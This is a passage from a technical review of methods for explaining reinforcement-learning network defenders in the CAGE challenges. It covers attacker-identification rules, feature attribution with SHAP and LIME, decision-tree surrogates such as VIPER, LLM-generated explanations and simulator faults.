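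Le and Stadler's results suggest that the history is worth using. They trained a PPO defender that received a state drawn from the particle filter instead of the raw observation. Over 100 steps against Meander, it lost 11.56 points on average, compared with 16.6 for the leading CAGE 2 entry. Against B-line, it lost 12.82, compared with 13.76 for the same entry. The two defenders also differed in design and training, so the belief state may not account for the whole gap.

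The particle filter predicts the next state by running the attacker's script, an advantage that a defender may lack. If the defender doesn't know whether it faces B-line or Meander, a fair audit should include possible states for both until the observations rule one out.

### Identifying the attacker in four steps

Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that four steps are enough to tell these two attackers apart. At each step they recorded the attacker's action, whether it succeeded, and how the state changed. They replaced network addresses, which vary between episodes, with the names of machines and subnets. They then drew the record as an action-outcome graph, with arrows for transitions between states.

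In the first four steps, B-line picks one machine and works towards controlling it, while Meander scans one machine after another. According to the Alan Turing Institute's description of the scripts, Meander gives scanning a higher priority than exploiting, so it scans every machine it has found before it attacks any of them.

Foley and colleagues derived a rule from the graphs. If the attacker scans two different machines within the first four steps, it is Meander. Otherwise, it is B-line or there is no attacker. They used the rule to choose between two specialist defenders, each trained against one of these scripted attackers.

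Their earlier defender, which won the first CAGE challenge, used a learned controller to make this choice. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* describes that controller as a reinforcement-learning agent that picked a specialist at every step. Foley and colleagues compared it with the rule and with a second new controller, a bandit. The bandit keeps a separate score for each possible answer after every four-step sequence of observations it has encountered, and it receives a reward only for naming the attacker correctly.

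| Controller | B-line identified | Meander identified |
|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 100% | 100% |
| Bandit | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier controller, four steps | 76.8% | 0% |
| Earlier controller, 100 steps | 30.3% | 42.9% |

Each result comes from 1,000 episodes, with either attacker equally likely. At four steps, the earlier controller was right about 38 percent of the time overall, which is worse than random guessing. The defender's observation always shows a scan, which helps explain the rule's perfect score.

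In the first CAGE challenge, the earlier controller lost 8.43 points on average, almost the same as the 8.41 lost by a controller that always had the attacker's identity. Its poor accuracy at identifying attackers therefore doesn't prove that it made poor decisions. Its training rewarded protecting the network, not identifying the attacker. The choice of specialist may matter little in the opening steps, when the attacker has done hardly any damage.

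The choice of specialist greatly affects the loss over a full CAGE 2 episode. One specialist trained against B-line lost about 13 points over 100 steps against B-line and 270 against Meander. With that specialist in the pair, replacing the learned controller with the rule reduced the average loss against Meander from 21.2 points to 17.3 but barely changed the loss against B-line.

### Why the rule needs exactly two attackers

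The rule works because every attack in the test follows one of two scripts. Scanning a second machine early reliably indicates Meander only because B-line never does it. If a third attacker scanned two machines and then headed straight for the operational server, the rule would classify it as Meander, although a defender trained against B-line might handle it better. An attacker that exploited each machine as soon as it found it, but still explored the whole network, would be classified as B-line.

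A learning attacker could also exploit the rule. The controller chooses a specialist only once, at the fourth step, so an attacker that scanned one extra machine at the start would face the Meander specialist for the rest of the episode. The 100 percent accuracy is therefore evidence only that the rule separates these two scripts, not that it would classify other attackers correctly.

The graphs have a similar limit, because they depend on the defender as well as the attacker. Foley and colleagues drew B-line's full graph twice, once without a defender and once against their trained one. The second graph had states and transitions missing from the first, because the defender had forced the attacker off its usual path. To recognise an attacker later in an episode, a developer would need graphs for each defender the attacker might face.

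The rule is only one line, so a developer can at least see which attackers would fool it. The bandit creates a new entry for each unfamiliar sequence of observations, which a developer could use as a warning that the attacker may be new. The Meander specialist would be the safer default in such cases. It lost about 25 points over 100 steps against B-line, an attacker it had never trained against, while the two new B-line specialists lost about 145 and 270 against Meander.

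## Measuring which observations drive a decision

A log of states and actions shows what a defender did, but not which parts of its observation led to the choice. Attribution methods try to measure this by hiding or changing parts of the observation and recording how the agent's choices or rewards change. Two of the best known, SHAP and LIME, come from work on classifiers, as Saulières notes. Unlike a classifier, a network defender makes a hundred decisions in a row, and each affects what it observes next.

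### Hiding a feature

In an ablation, the researcher hides one feature, runs the agent again and measures how much reward it loses. Foley and colleagues did this with three of their CAGE 2 specialists, one trained against Meander and two against B-line. They hid the attacker's access to each machine, the record of which machines the attacker had scanned, or whether the defender's previous action had succeeded.

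The B-line defenders differ mainly in their inputs. AK (action knowledge) receives the usual 52 bits plus one bit showing whether its previous action succeeded. SR (state representation) receives 27 decimal numbers, two for each machine and one for the previous action. The Meander defender has no input for the previous action. The table gives mean rewards where the researchers report them.

| Defender | Nothing hidden | Access hidden | Scans hidden | Previous action hidden |
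|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −17.71 | −781.23 | −44.70 | not an input |
| AK (B-line) | −14.43 | largest drop | little change in most episodes | −30.42 |
| SR (B-line) | −12.95 | large drop | largest drop | −40.6 |

A loss of 781 points over 100 steps is 7.8 points per step. If the attacker had root access to every machine, the defender would lose less than 5 points per step, plus one more if it restored a machine. The attacker must therefore have disrupted the operational server in at least a fifth of the steps, with the defender losing 10 points each time. Even the B-line specialists did far better against Meander, though they had never trained against it.

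Foley and colleagues don't say how they hid the features. If they set the access bits to zero, and zero means no attacker access, the defender's observations falsely showed every machine as clean, giving it little reason to evict anyone. The experiment would then test how the defender handles wrong information, which can do more damage than missing information.

Hiding a feature from a trained policy also doesn't show how much worse a defender would do if it had trained without that feature. When Foley and colleagues hid from AK whether its previous action had succeeded, its mean loss rose by 16 points. But their earlier defender, also trained with PPO against B-line, had never received this information, and it lost 16.80 points, only about 2 more than AK lost with it. The two defenders may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that AK had learned to depend on information it could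 have managed without. Retraining a defender several times without the feature would test this properly.

Averages can also hide rare failures. With scans hidden, AK did about as well as usual in most episodes, but its reward fell as low as −812.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Hiding one feature at a time can miss information that two features both supply. Suppose either a scan alarm or an access alarm is enough to make a defender protect a server. Hiding only one doesn't change the decision, so each looks useless, but hiding both would leave the server unprotected.

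Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of known and hidden features. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that excludes i, where n is the total number of features and v(C) is the agent's output given only the features in C. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to C. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in C come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

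For example, a defender might choose to remove an intruder from a server with these probabilities:

| Known features | Probability of Remove |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| scan only | 0.3 |
| access only | 0.7 |
| both | 0.9 |

With two features, each order of arrival has a weight of one half:

access = ½ [(0.7 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.55

scan = ½ [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.15

The credits add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always divides the whole amount, gives equal credit to features with equal effects, gives no credit to features that never make a difference, and, when two games are added together, gives each feature the sum of its credits in the two games.

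The number of sets doubles with each additional feature. The 52 bits of a CAGE 2 observation have about 4.5 quadrillion subsets, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this, estimates the values. A developer who sorts the features into three groups (access, scans and the previous action) has only eight sets and can evaluate all of them.

LIME, a simpler method, makes many slightly altered copies of one observation and records the policy's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to these results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and the coefficients serve as the explanation. If a defender's observation consists of bits, LIME alters it by flipping some of them. The formula describes the policy only near that one observation, and the result depends on how the developer defines "near".

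### Actions, predictions and performance

The output v can be the probability of an action, a forecast of reward or the reward itself, and the credits can differ greatly depending on which is used. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) calls these behaviour, predictions and outcomes, respectively.

They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, so the sign's direction gets credit for the action. But it gets no credit for the outcome, because a left turn would reach the destination in the same distance.

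Their noughts-and-crosses example shows that a square's credit for the outcome can differ from its credit for the prediction. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the predicted reward is always zero. No square helps to predict the result, so every square gets zero credit for the prediction. In the position they analyse, the opponent is about to complete a line. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the line and lose.

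When a developer applies SHAP to a deep Q-learning attacker's action values, or to a PPO agent's critic, the result explains a prediction of future reward. An input can be important to that prediction without affecting the agent's actions.

To explain an outcome, Beechey and colleagues hide features only in the state they are examining and leave them visible in every other state. Foley and colleagues' ablation seems to have hidden the access information throughout the episode, so one missed intruder could lead to many more. We therefore can't tell from the fall to −781 which decisions depended on that information. A developer could find out by restoring a saved state, hiding the access information for a single step and letting the episode continue normally.

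### Do the defenders know what they are doing?

Foley and colleagues also applied SHAP to the three defenders. Access ranked first and scans second for all of them, and the previous action came last for AK and SR. This order doesn't match SR's ablation results, where hiding scans hurt performance most. The two results may be compatible, because a feature can have a modest effect on most actions and still be essential in a few high-stakes situations. It is also unclear what the SHAP values measure. The researchers describe them as effects on the reward, but SHAP normally explains a neural network's output, and the researchers don't say which output they used.

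The categories also differ in size, with access and activity each taking up 26 of AK's 53 bits and the previous action only one. If the ranking adds up credit across bits, this puts the previous action at a disadvantage. The activity bits record exploits as well as scans, so hiding both bits for each machine would have removed information about exploits too, despite the label "scan".

Foley and colleagues wanted to know whether the defenders were really protecting the network or doing so as a side effect of some unintended objective. They conclude from the importance of access that the defenders "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts".

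The results show that access affects what the defenders do, but not that the defenders respond to an intruder by evicting it from the machine it is on. Access would also have a high attribution for a defender that responded to every intrusion by installing a decoy on some other server.

A developer can easily test the narrower claim by changing the access reading for one machine and checking whether the probability of Remove or Restore rises for that machine rather than for others. The user machine that the attacker holds from the start offers a harder test, because the defender can't free it. A defender that leaves this machine alone but evicts intruders elsewhere has learned to tell useful evictions from useless ones, while one that keeps trying may be reacting to any sign of access. With both tests, the developer can describe what the defender has learned without assuming that it is aware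 of anything.

### Impossible observations and shared credit

Calculating v(C) requires knowing how the agent would act without some of its inputs. The policy network always takes a complete observation, so the missing values need replacements. A fixed placeholder is a poor choice because the agent never learned that it means "unknown".

SHAP usually replaces the features it leaves out with values from other observations, which can create combinations that don't occur in the network. In CAGE 2, for example, the attacker has to pass through other machines to reach the operational server. Mixing two observations can produce one in which the attacker has root access to that server but has never touched the enterprise subnet. The policy wasn't trained on such observations, so its response may be arbitrary.

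Beechey and colleagues prefer to average the policy's choices over real observations that match the known features. This avoids impossible combinations of features but changes how credit is divided among correlated ones. Suppose a defender restores a server whenever its access alarm is on and ignores its scan alarm. Both alarms are on in half of the observations and off in the other half. When both are on, the credits for restoring the server are as follows.

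| How the gaps are filled | Access | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing values from different observations | 0.5 | 0 |
| Matching real observations | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mixing gives credit only to the feature that the policy uses. Matching gives the scan alarm half the credit, because knowing about the scan is enough to infer that the access alarm is on too. A developer looking for a fault in the policy network would want to know that it ignores scans, and matching would hide this. Mixing reveals it here only because this simple rule behaves predictably even for impossible observations.

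Shah, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks*, gave a defender of connected-vehicle networks an estimate of the attacker's intentions. Using SHAP, LIME and a third method, they conclude that this estimate contributes strongly to decisions when the attacker changes strategy. But the defender calculates the estimate from its observations, so credit could shift between the estimate and the observations depending on how the method fills in the values it leaves out. Their comparison with a PPO defender that has no such estimate is a better test of whether the estimate helps.

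Attributions also depend on how a developer encodes the inputs. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that dividing a continuous feature into ranges can change its apparent importance, and that someone can use this to make a model seem to rely less on a sensitive feature such as race. AK and SR receive much the same information in different encodings, so their attributions may differ partly because of the encoding. The rest of the difference may reflect real differences between two separately trained policies.

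Averaging a feature's credits across states can hide its influence, because positive and negative credits cancel. In the example above, matching gives each feature a credit of +0.25 when both alarms are on and −0.25 when both are off, so each feature's average is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is always zero when it covers all the states an agent visits, weighted by how often the agent visits them. A developer who wants a summary should average the absolute values of the credits or look at one kind of situation at a time.

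### Memory and changes over time

Many agents carry information from one step to the next. If a defender's memory still contains information about a scan from ten steps ago, an attribution that covers only the current observation can't measure the scan's effect on the decision. The developer has to include the agent's memory among the features, or remove the scan from the earlier observations and rerun the agent from that point.

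Goel and colleagues object that SHAP and LIME provide only snapshots of a policy and can't follow it as it develops. Newer methods weaken this objection. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to predict Shapley values and keep updating it while the agent learns. They tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough to calculate the exact values. When the agent improved quickly, errors rose sharply if the network was updated only once or twice per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty updates.

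Beechey and Şimşek also ran their method on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably, but nobody could check the explanations against exact values. CAGE 2 has far more states, so a developer using the method there would be unable to check them either.

### Explanations that conceal the real reason

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that exploits unrealistic inputs. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the attack uses models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and a common version of SHAP create. The explanations therefore mostly reflect the non-discriminatory behaviour.

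*SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to block the attack. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the attack with models made of simple if-statements about race or gender, so the correct explanation is known in advance. It presents its own method as immune. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers guarantees for models that combine predictions from random subsets of the input. It also describes a different attack, in which someone alters an input so that the model makes a mistake while the explanation stays the same.

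A company that buys a defender and relies on the seller's explanations is at greater risk of deliberate deception than a developer studying an agent built in-house, who has little reason to fear it. An intruder who can influence what the defender observes might also try to cause an error that leaves the explanation looking normal. The attack by Slack and colleagues shows that, even without an adversary, an attribution may reveal little about an agent's real decisions if it depends on inputs the agent never encounters.

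### SHAP and LIME compared with training signals

Goel and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, CODEX-style clustering and their own training signals at episodes 10 and 25. They used SHAP and LIME to explain the ProbeLinux action at both episodes because the attacker's logits favoured it by episode 25.

At episode 10, the attributions were small and spread over many features. By episode 25, a feature labelled "Success: ProbeLinux" made the largest positive contribution, and features that recorded failures made negative ones. LIME gave much the same picture, except that successful Windows probes also contributed early on. The researchers then rated the methods:

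| Method | Detects a change of phase | Detects instability | Diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | no | no | low |
| LIME | no | no | low |
| CODEX | roughly | no | moderate |
| Their own signals | yes | yes | high |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, without measuring success rates. They also treat their own logit charts as the "behavioural ground truth" for interpreting the other methods, so their approach is bound to agree with the standard. They acknowledge that the methods explain different things and aren't directly comparable, and that they haven't tested their framework with practitioners.

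The SHAP and LIME results also conflict with the table. Between the two episodes, both methods changed from many small contributions to a few large ones, while the logits changed from near equality to a clear ranking. With only two snapshots, neither the two methods nor the logit charts could show when the change happened.

SHAP may have revealed something that the logits did not. If "Success: ProbeLinux" records earlier successful probes, a successful probe makes the attacker more likely to probe again. Goel and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence, but it could equally be a habit of repeating whatever worked last. They later found that disabling ProbeLinux hardly reduced the reward, which fits the second interpretation better.

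### A fair test

That later experiment was nearly a fair comparison. The researchers knew exactly when the defender had disabled each action, but they examined only the TD error and the reward. Applying SHAP and LIME to versions of the attacker saved before and after each change would have shown whether those methods also detected it.

A full test would use many training runs, and the organisers would plant a fault in some of them. The faults should vary, because each method suits some faults better than others.

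| Planted fault | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| An extra input reveals which machine holds the next password | the agent relies on that input |
| A useless connection earns a small reward every time | the agent repeats the connection for the reward |
| A defender disables an action halfway through | which action stopped working, and when |
| The learning rate is too high | training is unstable, though the network hasn't changed |
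| None | no fault |

Attribution should do best on the leaked input, and TD error should do best on the disabled action. If a test included only one of these faults, the choice of fault would largely determine which method did better.

Analysts would receive the results of one method for each run, without knowing whether the run had a fault. They would then identify what was wrong and when it began, using alarm rules they had fixed beforehand. Every method should use the same saved versions of the agent and a similar amount of computation. Another group of analysts should get only the reward curve and the attack log, since an elaborate method is worth using only if it beats these. False alarms on healthy runs should count against a method.

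Checking whether attributions are correct requires policies with known rules, like the if-statements in *Rule of Thumb*. In CAGE 2, the developer could write a defender that restores a machine when its access alarm is on and otherwise does nothing. For this defender, a method meant to identify the inputs a policy uses should assign no importance to scans, even though scans and access usually occur together.

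The last step would be a trial in which developers repair faulty agents. The organisers would randomly assign each developer an explanation method, then measure how long the repair takes and how well the repaired agent performs in new episodes. Asking developers whether the explanation helped would not be enough, because a clear and convincing explanation can still point to the wrong fault.

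## Replacing the policy with a readable model

An attribution shows which parts of an observation mattered to a decision, but not the rule that connects them to the action. Some researchers therefore build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy and that people can read. A surrogate explains the policy only if it has high fidelity, meaning it acts as the policy would. Readability can reduce fidelity, since a model short enough to read may be too simple to imitate a neural network well.

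### Trees of likely actions

In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) draw a tree of the actions an agent is likely to take next. The root is the action the policy chooses now, and each branch leads to an action it may choose afterwards. They designed the trees for people who work alongside an agent, such as an analyst who has to approve a defender's recommendations and wants to know what actions are likely to follow.

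The algorithm makes many copies of the current situation and runs the policy's chosen action on each copy in a simulator. Because outcomes are random, the copies end up in different states, which the algorithm groups by the action the policy would choose next. It merges groups when doing so lowers the action value only slightly, then repeats the process for each remaining group.

Suppose a defender has just scanned subnet 1, and the algorithm has 1,000 simulated futures. The policy would scan subnet 1 again in 820 of them, clean a workstation in 130 and scan subnet 2 in 50. The algorithm first tries to put all 1,000 under the most common action. If scanning subnet 1 instead of cleaning loses 4 points of action value, and scanning subnet 1 instead of subnet 2 loses 0.1 points, the total loss is

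130 × 4 + 50 × 0.1 = 525

That loss exceeds the limit of 10 points, so the algorithm gives cleaning its own branch. This reduces the loss to 5 points, so the algorithm stops. The tree now has a branch for scanning subnet 1, labelled 87 percent, and a branch for cleaning a workstation, labelled 13 percent. It no longer includes the scans of subnet 2.

Mern and colleagues tested their trees by using them to guide the agent. In one task, the agent picks the cities in which to start vaccinating during a pandemic. The neural network scored −149.8 on average and the trees −152.2, which is 1.6 percent worse. LIME's linear formulas did 23.0 percent worse than the network. One of the trees also showed that the policy started with the cities that had the most people still to protect, rather than the most infected cities. This gave the vaccine time to work.

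The 1.6 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the neural network still chose the actions and the tree only limited it to those on the next set of branches. The figure therefore measures how much this restriction reduced performance, and predictions of the agent's actions from the tree alone might be much worse. In a simple grid world, the original policy also chose freely whenever the agent reached the end of a branch, which made shallow trees look better. Limiting the depth to three cut the loss from 4.4 to 1.3 percent.

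These trees show little detail about rare events. In the vaccine task, the algorithm didn't extend any branch reached by fewer than 250 of the 2,000 simulated futures. With that threshold, a tree for a network defender would show only one action in response to an attack that happens in one in ten simulated futures.

In the network-defence task, an attacker tries to reach a data server. The network also has four subnets, each with ten workstations and a server. Mern and colleagues show the first three layers of one tree. In most futures the defender keeps scanning the first subnet, and it cleans a workstation only after detecting malware.

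They give no fidelity figure for this tree, and merging could have distorted it. The defender's reward is zero unless the attacker reaches the data server, so which subnet it scans may barely change the action value. The branch for scanning the first subnet could then include futures in which the policy would scan a different one. A developer could check by listing the policy's choice in every future on that branch, and by growing more trees from situations in which the attacker starts elsewhere.

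### Decision trees and VIPER

A decision tree is a surrogate made of questions about the observation, such as "is there an access alarm on the operational server?" Each path through the questions ends in an action. A decision tree gives an action for every observation, whereas a policy tree covers only the futures that can follow from one situation.

One way to build a readable model is to fit a decision tree to a record of what the neural network does. But the tree's first mistake can lead to a situation that the network would have avoided, and the record has no examples of it. An older method called DAgger runs the tree, adds to the record what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and fits a new tree.

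Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended this method in an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected reward from following the network's policy, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER samples training examples in proportion to their weights, so a small tree uses its few splits on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

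Bastani and colleagues used an artificial task to prove that choosing the surrogate that agrees with the network most often can mean choosing the worse one. A policy that disagreed with the network only a few times per episode, regardless of the episode's length, earned no reward, while another that disagreed in a large share of the steps earned almost the maximum.

For PPO agents, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of action values. A state's weight is then the gap between its highest and lowest logits, which measures the agent's confidence rather than the harm a wrong action would do. A state with logits of 10, 1 and 0 gets five times the weight of a state with logits of 2, 1 and 0, even if the first decision is trivial and a mistake in the second could lose a server. For a PPO defender, restoring saved simulator states and trying the alternatives would be a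 safer way to estimate the harm from mistakes.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks' perfect scores at balancing a pole and playing the video game Pong. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that they could prove correct. When they checked a tree for a simplified version of Pong, they found a case in which it would miss the ball, and fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. A proof about the tree doesn't establish how the original network behaves wherever the two act differently.

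Later methods outperform VIPER. Saulières reports that one, MoËT, imitates networks more closely and earns more reward. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), imitating a complex policy wastes a small tree's limited capacity, and training small trees directly on the task works much better. A tree trained that way may be a good defender, but it would have to replace the existing network, because it doesn't explain a network it never imitated.

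### Why high agreement can mean little

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines fidelity as the share of recorded observations held out of training for which the tree and the network choose the same action. This measure can be very misleading for a defender that rarely needs to act.

Suppose a defender should wait on 95 steps in 100 and restore a machine on the other five. A tree that always waits has 95 percent fidelity but never restores a machine. Even a tree with 97 percent fidelity could miss three of the five restores.

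VIPER's weights correct for this. Suppose an unnecessary restore costs 1 point and a missed one costs 20.

| Correct action | Steps | Cost of a mistake | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| Restore | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The tree that always waits now agrees on 95 of 195 points, or 49 percent. A tree that always restores would agree on 51 percent, so the algorithm can do well only by finding a question that separates the two situations. Reporting agreement separately for each action also reveals the problem, because the tree that always waits is right on every wait and wrong on every restore.

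Real defenders can be this lopsided. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested learned defenders on a network of virtual machines, and one defender waited 94 percent of the time. In a simpler simulator, some defenders trained by Bates and colleagues restored a machine on all 100 steps of an episode. A tree that always answered "restore" would match their choice of action type perfectly, but it would omit the only thing they decide, which machine to restore.

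Fidelity varies widely in published results from other fields. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, imitated a PPO policy with a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the policy's top action in 78.3 percent of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9 percent when a match among the top three counted. For a network defender, the second choice might be to restore the wrong machine, so the higher figure would offer little reassurance. A forest of 100 trees with about 190,000 nodes in total matched the top action less often, in 63.3 percent of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the forest averaged over inconsistent examples, because they had trained both models on actions sampled from the policy's probabilities.

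Size also limits what people can learn from a tree. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* contain about 1,800 questions each when paths can be up to 15 questions long. A person can follow the path to one decision but cannot read the whole tree as a strategy.

Similar scores don't prove that a decision tree makes the same decisions as the network it imitates. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares the scores of such trees and networks. In one simulated robot-running task, the tree earned 5,023 points and the network 8,898. In a moon-landing game, the tree earned 233 points and the network 149. Unless that second gap is due to chance, the tree must be landing the craft differently from the network.

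### Networks of any size

Nyberg and colleagues tried to imitate one of their defenders with a decision tree. The defender uses a graph neural network, whose input is a graph of facts such as which machines connect to each other and which have alerts. The graph includes each machine's type but not its name, so the policy can apply the same rule in a network of any size. The tree's inputs, however, were facts about particular machines. They concluded that the tree didn't fully represent the policy, but gave no fidelity figure.

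Suppose the policy has learned to isolate any machine that connects to one with an alert. A tree with named inputs has to learn this separately for each pair of connected machines. The test network had 37 machines, which allows up to 1,332 (37 × 36) combinations of an alert on one machine and a response on another. If someone adds a machine, the tree has no test for it, while the neural network can still apply its rule. The tree could therefore match every recorded decision in one network without capturing the general rule the policy had learned.

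With variables, the rule takes only one line: isolate X if X connects to Y and Y has an alert. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that inductive logic programming, which learns logical statements from examples, might extract such rules, but they didn't try it.

A simpler option would be to train one tree on individual machines, using inputs such as the number of alerts on a machine and on its neighbours. The same tree would apply to every machine, which could also help in CAGE 4, where the machines change from one episode to the next. However, it would miss decisions that depend on comparing machines across the whole network.

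### Explanations built into the agent

Some researchers design the agent so that part of its decision process is readable from the start. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a CAGE 2 defender based on a behaviour tree, a kind of flow chart of checks and actions. Some parts of the tree are learned models, including one that predicts the attacker's next action. The tree shows which part is in control, but a neural network inside it is as hard to read as any other.

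*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) builds the explanation into training. Its defender uses a graph of which programs started other programs, opened files or made network connections, and it estimates how far an intrusion has progressed. An explanation method identifies the parts of the graph that matter most to this estimate, and a separate calculation identifies which features influence the choice of action. Training penalizes the defender when the two disagree and rewards it when its explanations are concentrated and consistent.

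In a test network with emulated intrusions, this defender prevented 89.6 percent of attacks from reaching critical stages such as data theft. An earlier version without the explanation terms prevented 84.7 percent. The F1 score, a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms, rose from 0.887 to 0.915.

Phan and Bauschert measured faithfulness by removing the parts of the input that an explanation had identified and recording how much the model's confidence fell. The score was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for explanations of the earlier defender. This tests faithfulness more directly than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, but removing parts of a graph, like using SHAP, can create inputs that never occur in practice.

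The two scores also come from different policies. Training may have produced a policy that is easier to explain, which helps someone building a new defender but not someone trying to explain an existing one. A separate confidence score for the explanations rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but this is weak evidence because training rewarded the agent for raising that score.

C-MADF, the system in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), restricts what the defender can do. It learns a graph of causes and effects from past records and turns it into a roadmap of permitted steps. For example, the defender can't go from a first alert to a resolved threat without gathering evidence. Two policies then choose among the permitted steps, one rewarded mainly for stopping threats and the other for avoiding needless disruption. If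 they disagree strongly, or if an "explainability-transparency score" is too low, the system passes the decision to a person.

The roadmap accurately describes what the agent can't do, because the software enforces it. Neither the roadmap nor the transparency score explains why the agent chose one permitted step over another. The score combines measures of how concentrated the attributions are, how familiar the situation is and how certain the policies are. An agent that had become certain about a useless action, like the PPO attacker that got stuck in CC500, could score well on certainty.

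On a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of harmless cases, while three other systems flagged between 8.4 and 11.2 percent. This test measures how well C-MADF distinguishes attacks from harmless traffic, not whether its explanations are correct. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad also report that the transparency score tends to be higher when the two policies agree, but the score is calculated partly from that agreement.

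The paper doesn't test whether the explanations match the real decision process or study how analysts use them. It also describes the score's role inconsistently. In one passage the score is part of the training objective, and in another it affects only whether the system acts or calls a person.

### Putting a policy into words

Language models can explain a surrogate's decisions in ordinary sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate an agent. For each decision, they give a language model the tree's path of questions and answers and have it write an explanation. They tested this on simple games, mainly a search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims.

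In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about four times as high with these explanations as with none. Participants predicted about as well with them as with explanations by a human expert. However, they couldn't reliably tell when an explanation contained invented information.

The agents in the accuracy tests followed hand-written rules, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the agent's real strategy. Some situations were consistent with two strategies: clearing rubble at once or exploring every room first. When the agent was exploring, explanations based on the tree's path identified its strategy 90 percent of the time. Without the path, the language model was wrong every time, describing the agent as trying to rescue people even when given a record of its earlier moves.

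The same thing could easily happen with a network attacker. A language model given a log full of ProbeWindows actions might describe careful reconnaissance, because that is the most familiar reason to probe a machine, even if the attacker is undertrained. Adding a decision path helps only if the tree imitates the policy accurately. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their explanations match an agent's actual decision process.

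*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) uses a language model in network defence to turn DeepXplain's output into incident reports. The program splits each report into claims and checks them against DeepXplain's evidence. If fewer than 80 percent of the claims match, it generates the report again. On average, the evidence supported 92 percent of the claims, compared with 68 percent when the same language model received the output without this structure or checking.

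Part of the improvement comes from rejecting reports that score poorly on the same measure. Without that check, the figure was 86 percent. Fixed-template reports contained slightly fewer invented events than DeepFaith's (5.2 versus 6.1 percent) but often left out critical evidence.

The measure that Phan and colleagues call faithfulness compares the report with DeepXplain's evidence, not with the policy. If DeepXplain identifies the wrong program as the reason for isolating a machine, a report that repeats the mistake still gets the highest score. A stricter test would use a defender with a known but unusual rule, such as restoring machines after a scan and ignoring access alarms. If the report described it as responding to break-ins, the error would be obvious.

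## How simulators, rewards and scoring distort the record

An incident report can match its evidence perfectly and still be wrong if the evidence is wrong. Every method covered so far has this weakness, because they all use data from a simulator. When the simulator drops an action or leaves out an event, the resulting pattern in the data can look like a habit of the agent.

Rice and colleagues found several faults of this kind when they audited CAGE Challenge 4 in November 2026. They tested its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, each of which controls a team of five agents. KEEP's neural network takes in a graph of the computer network, while H-MARL Expert is a hierarchy of smaller policies. The researchers first ran both defenders as published, and the scores almost matched the published ones. KEEP scored −191.34, compared with the published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored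 −131.34, compared with −129.53. The faults they then found therefore affect the benchmark that other researchers use.

### Orders that never run

Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and the organisers' instructions tell agents to wait for one action to finish before choosing another. Suppose an agent doesn't wait:

1. At step 10, the agent starts to restore machine A, which keeps it busy until step 14.
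2. At step 12, it orders a Restore on machine B.
3. The simulator finds that the agent is busy and discards the new order, without queuing it or reporting an error.
4. The log lists the agent's action at step 12 as Sleep.
5. The team loses one point anyway, because the simulator charges for every Restore that an agent orders, whether or not it runs.

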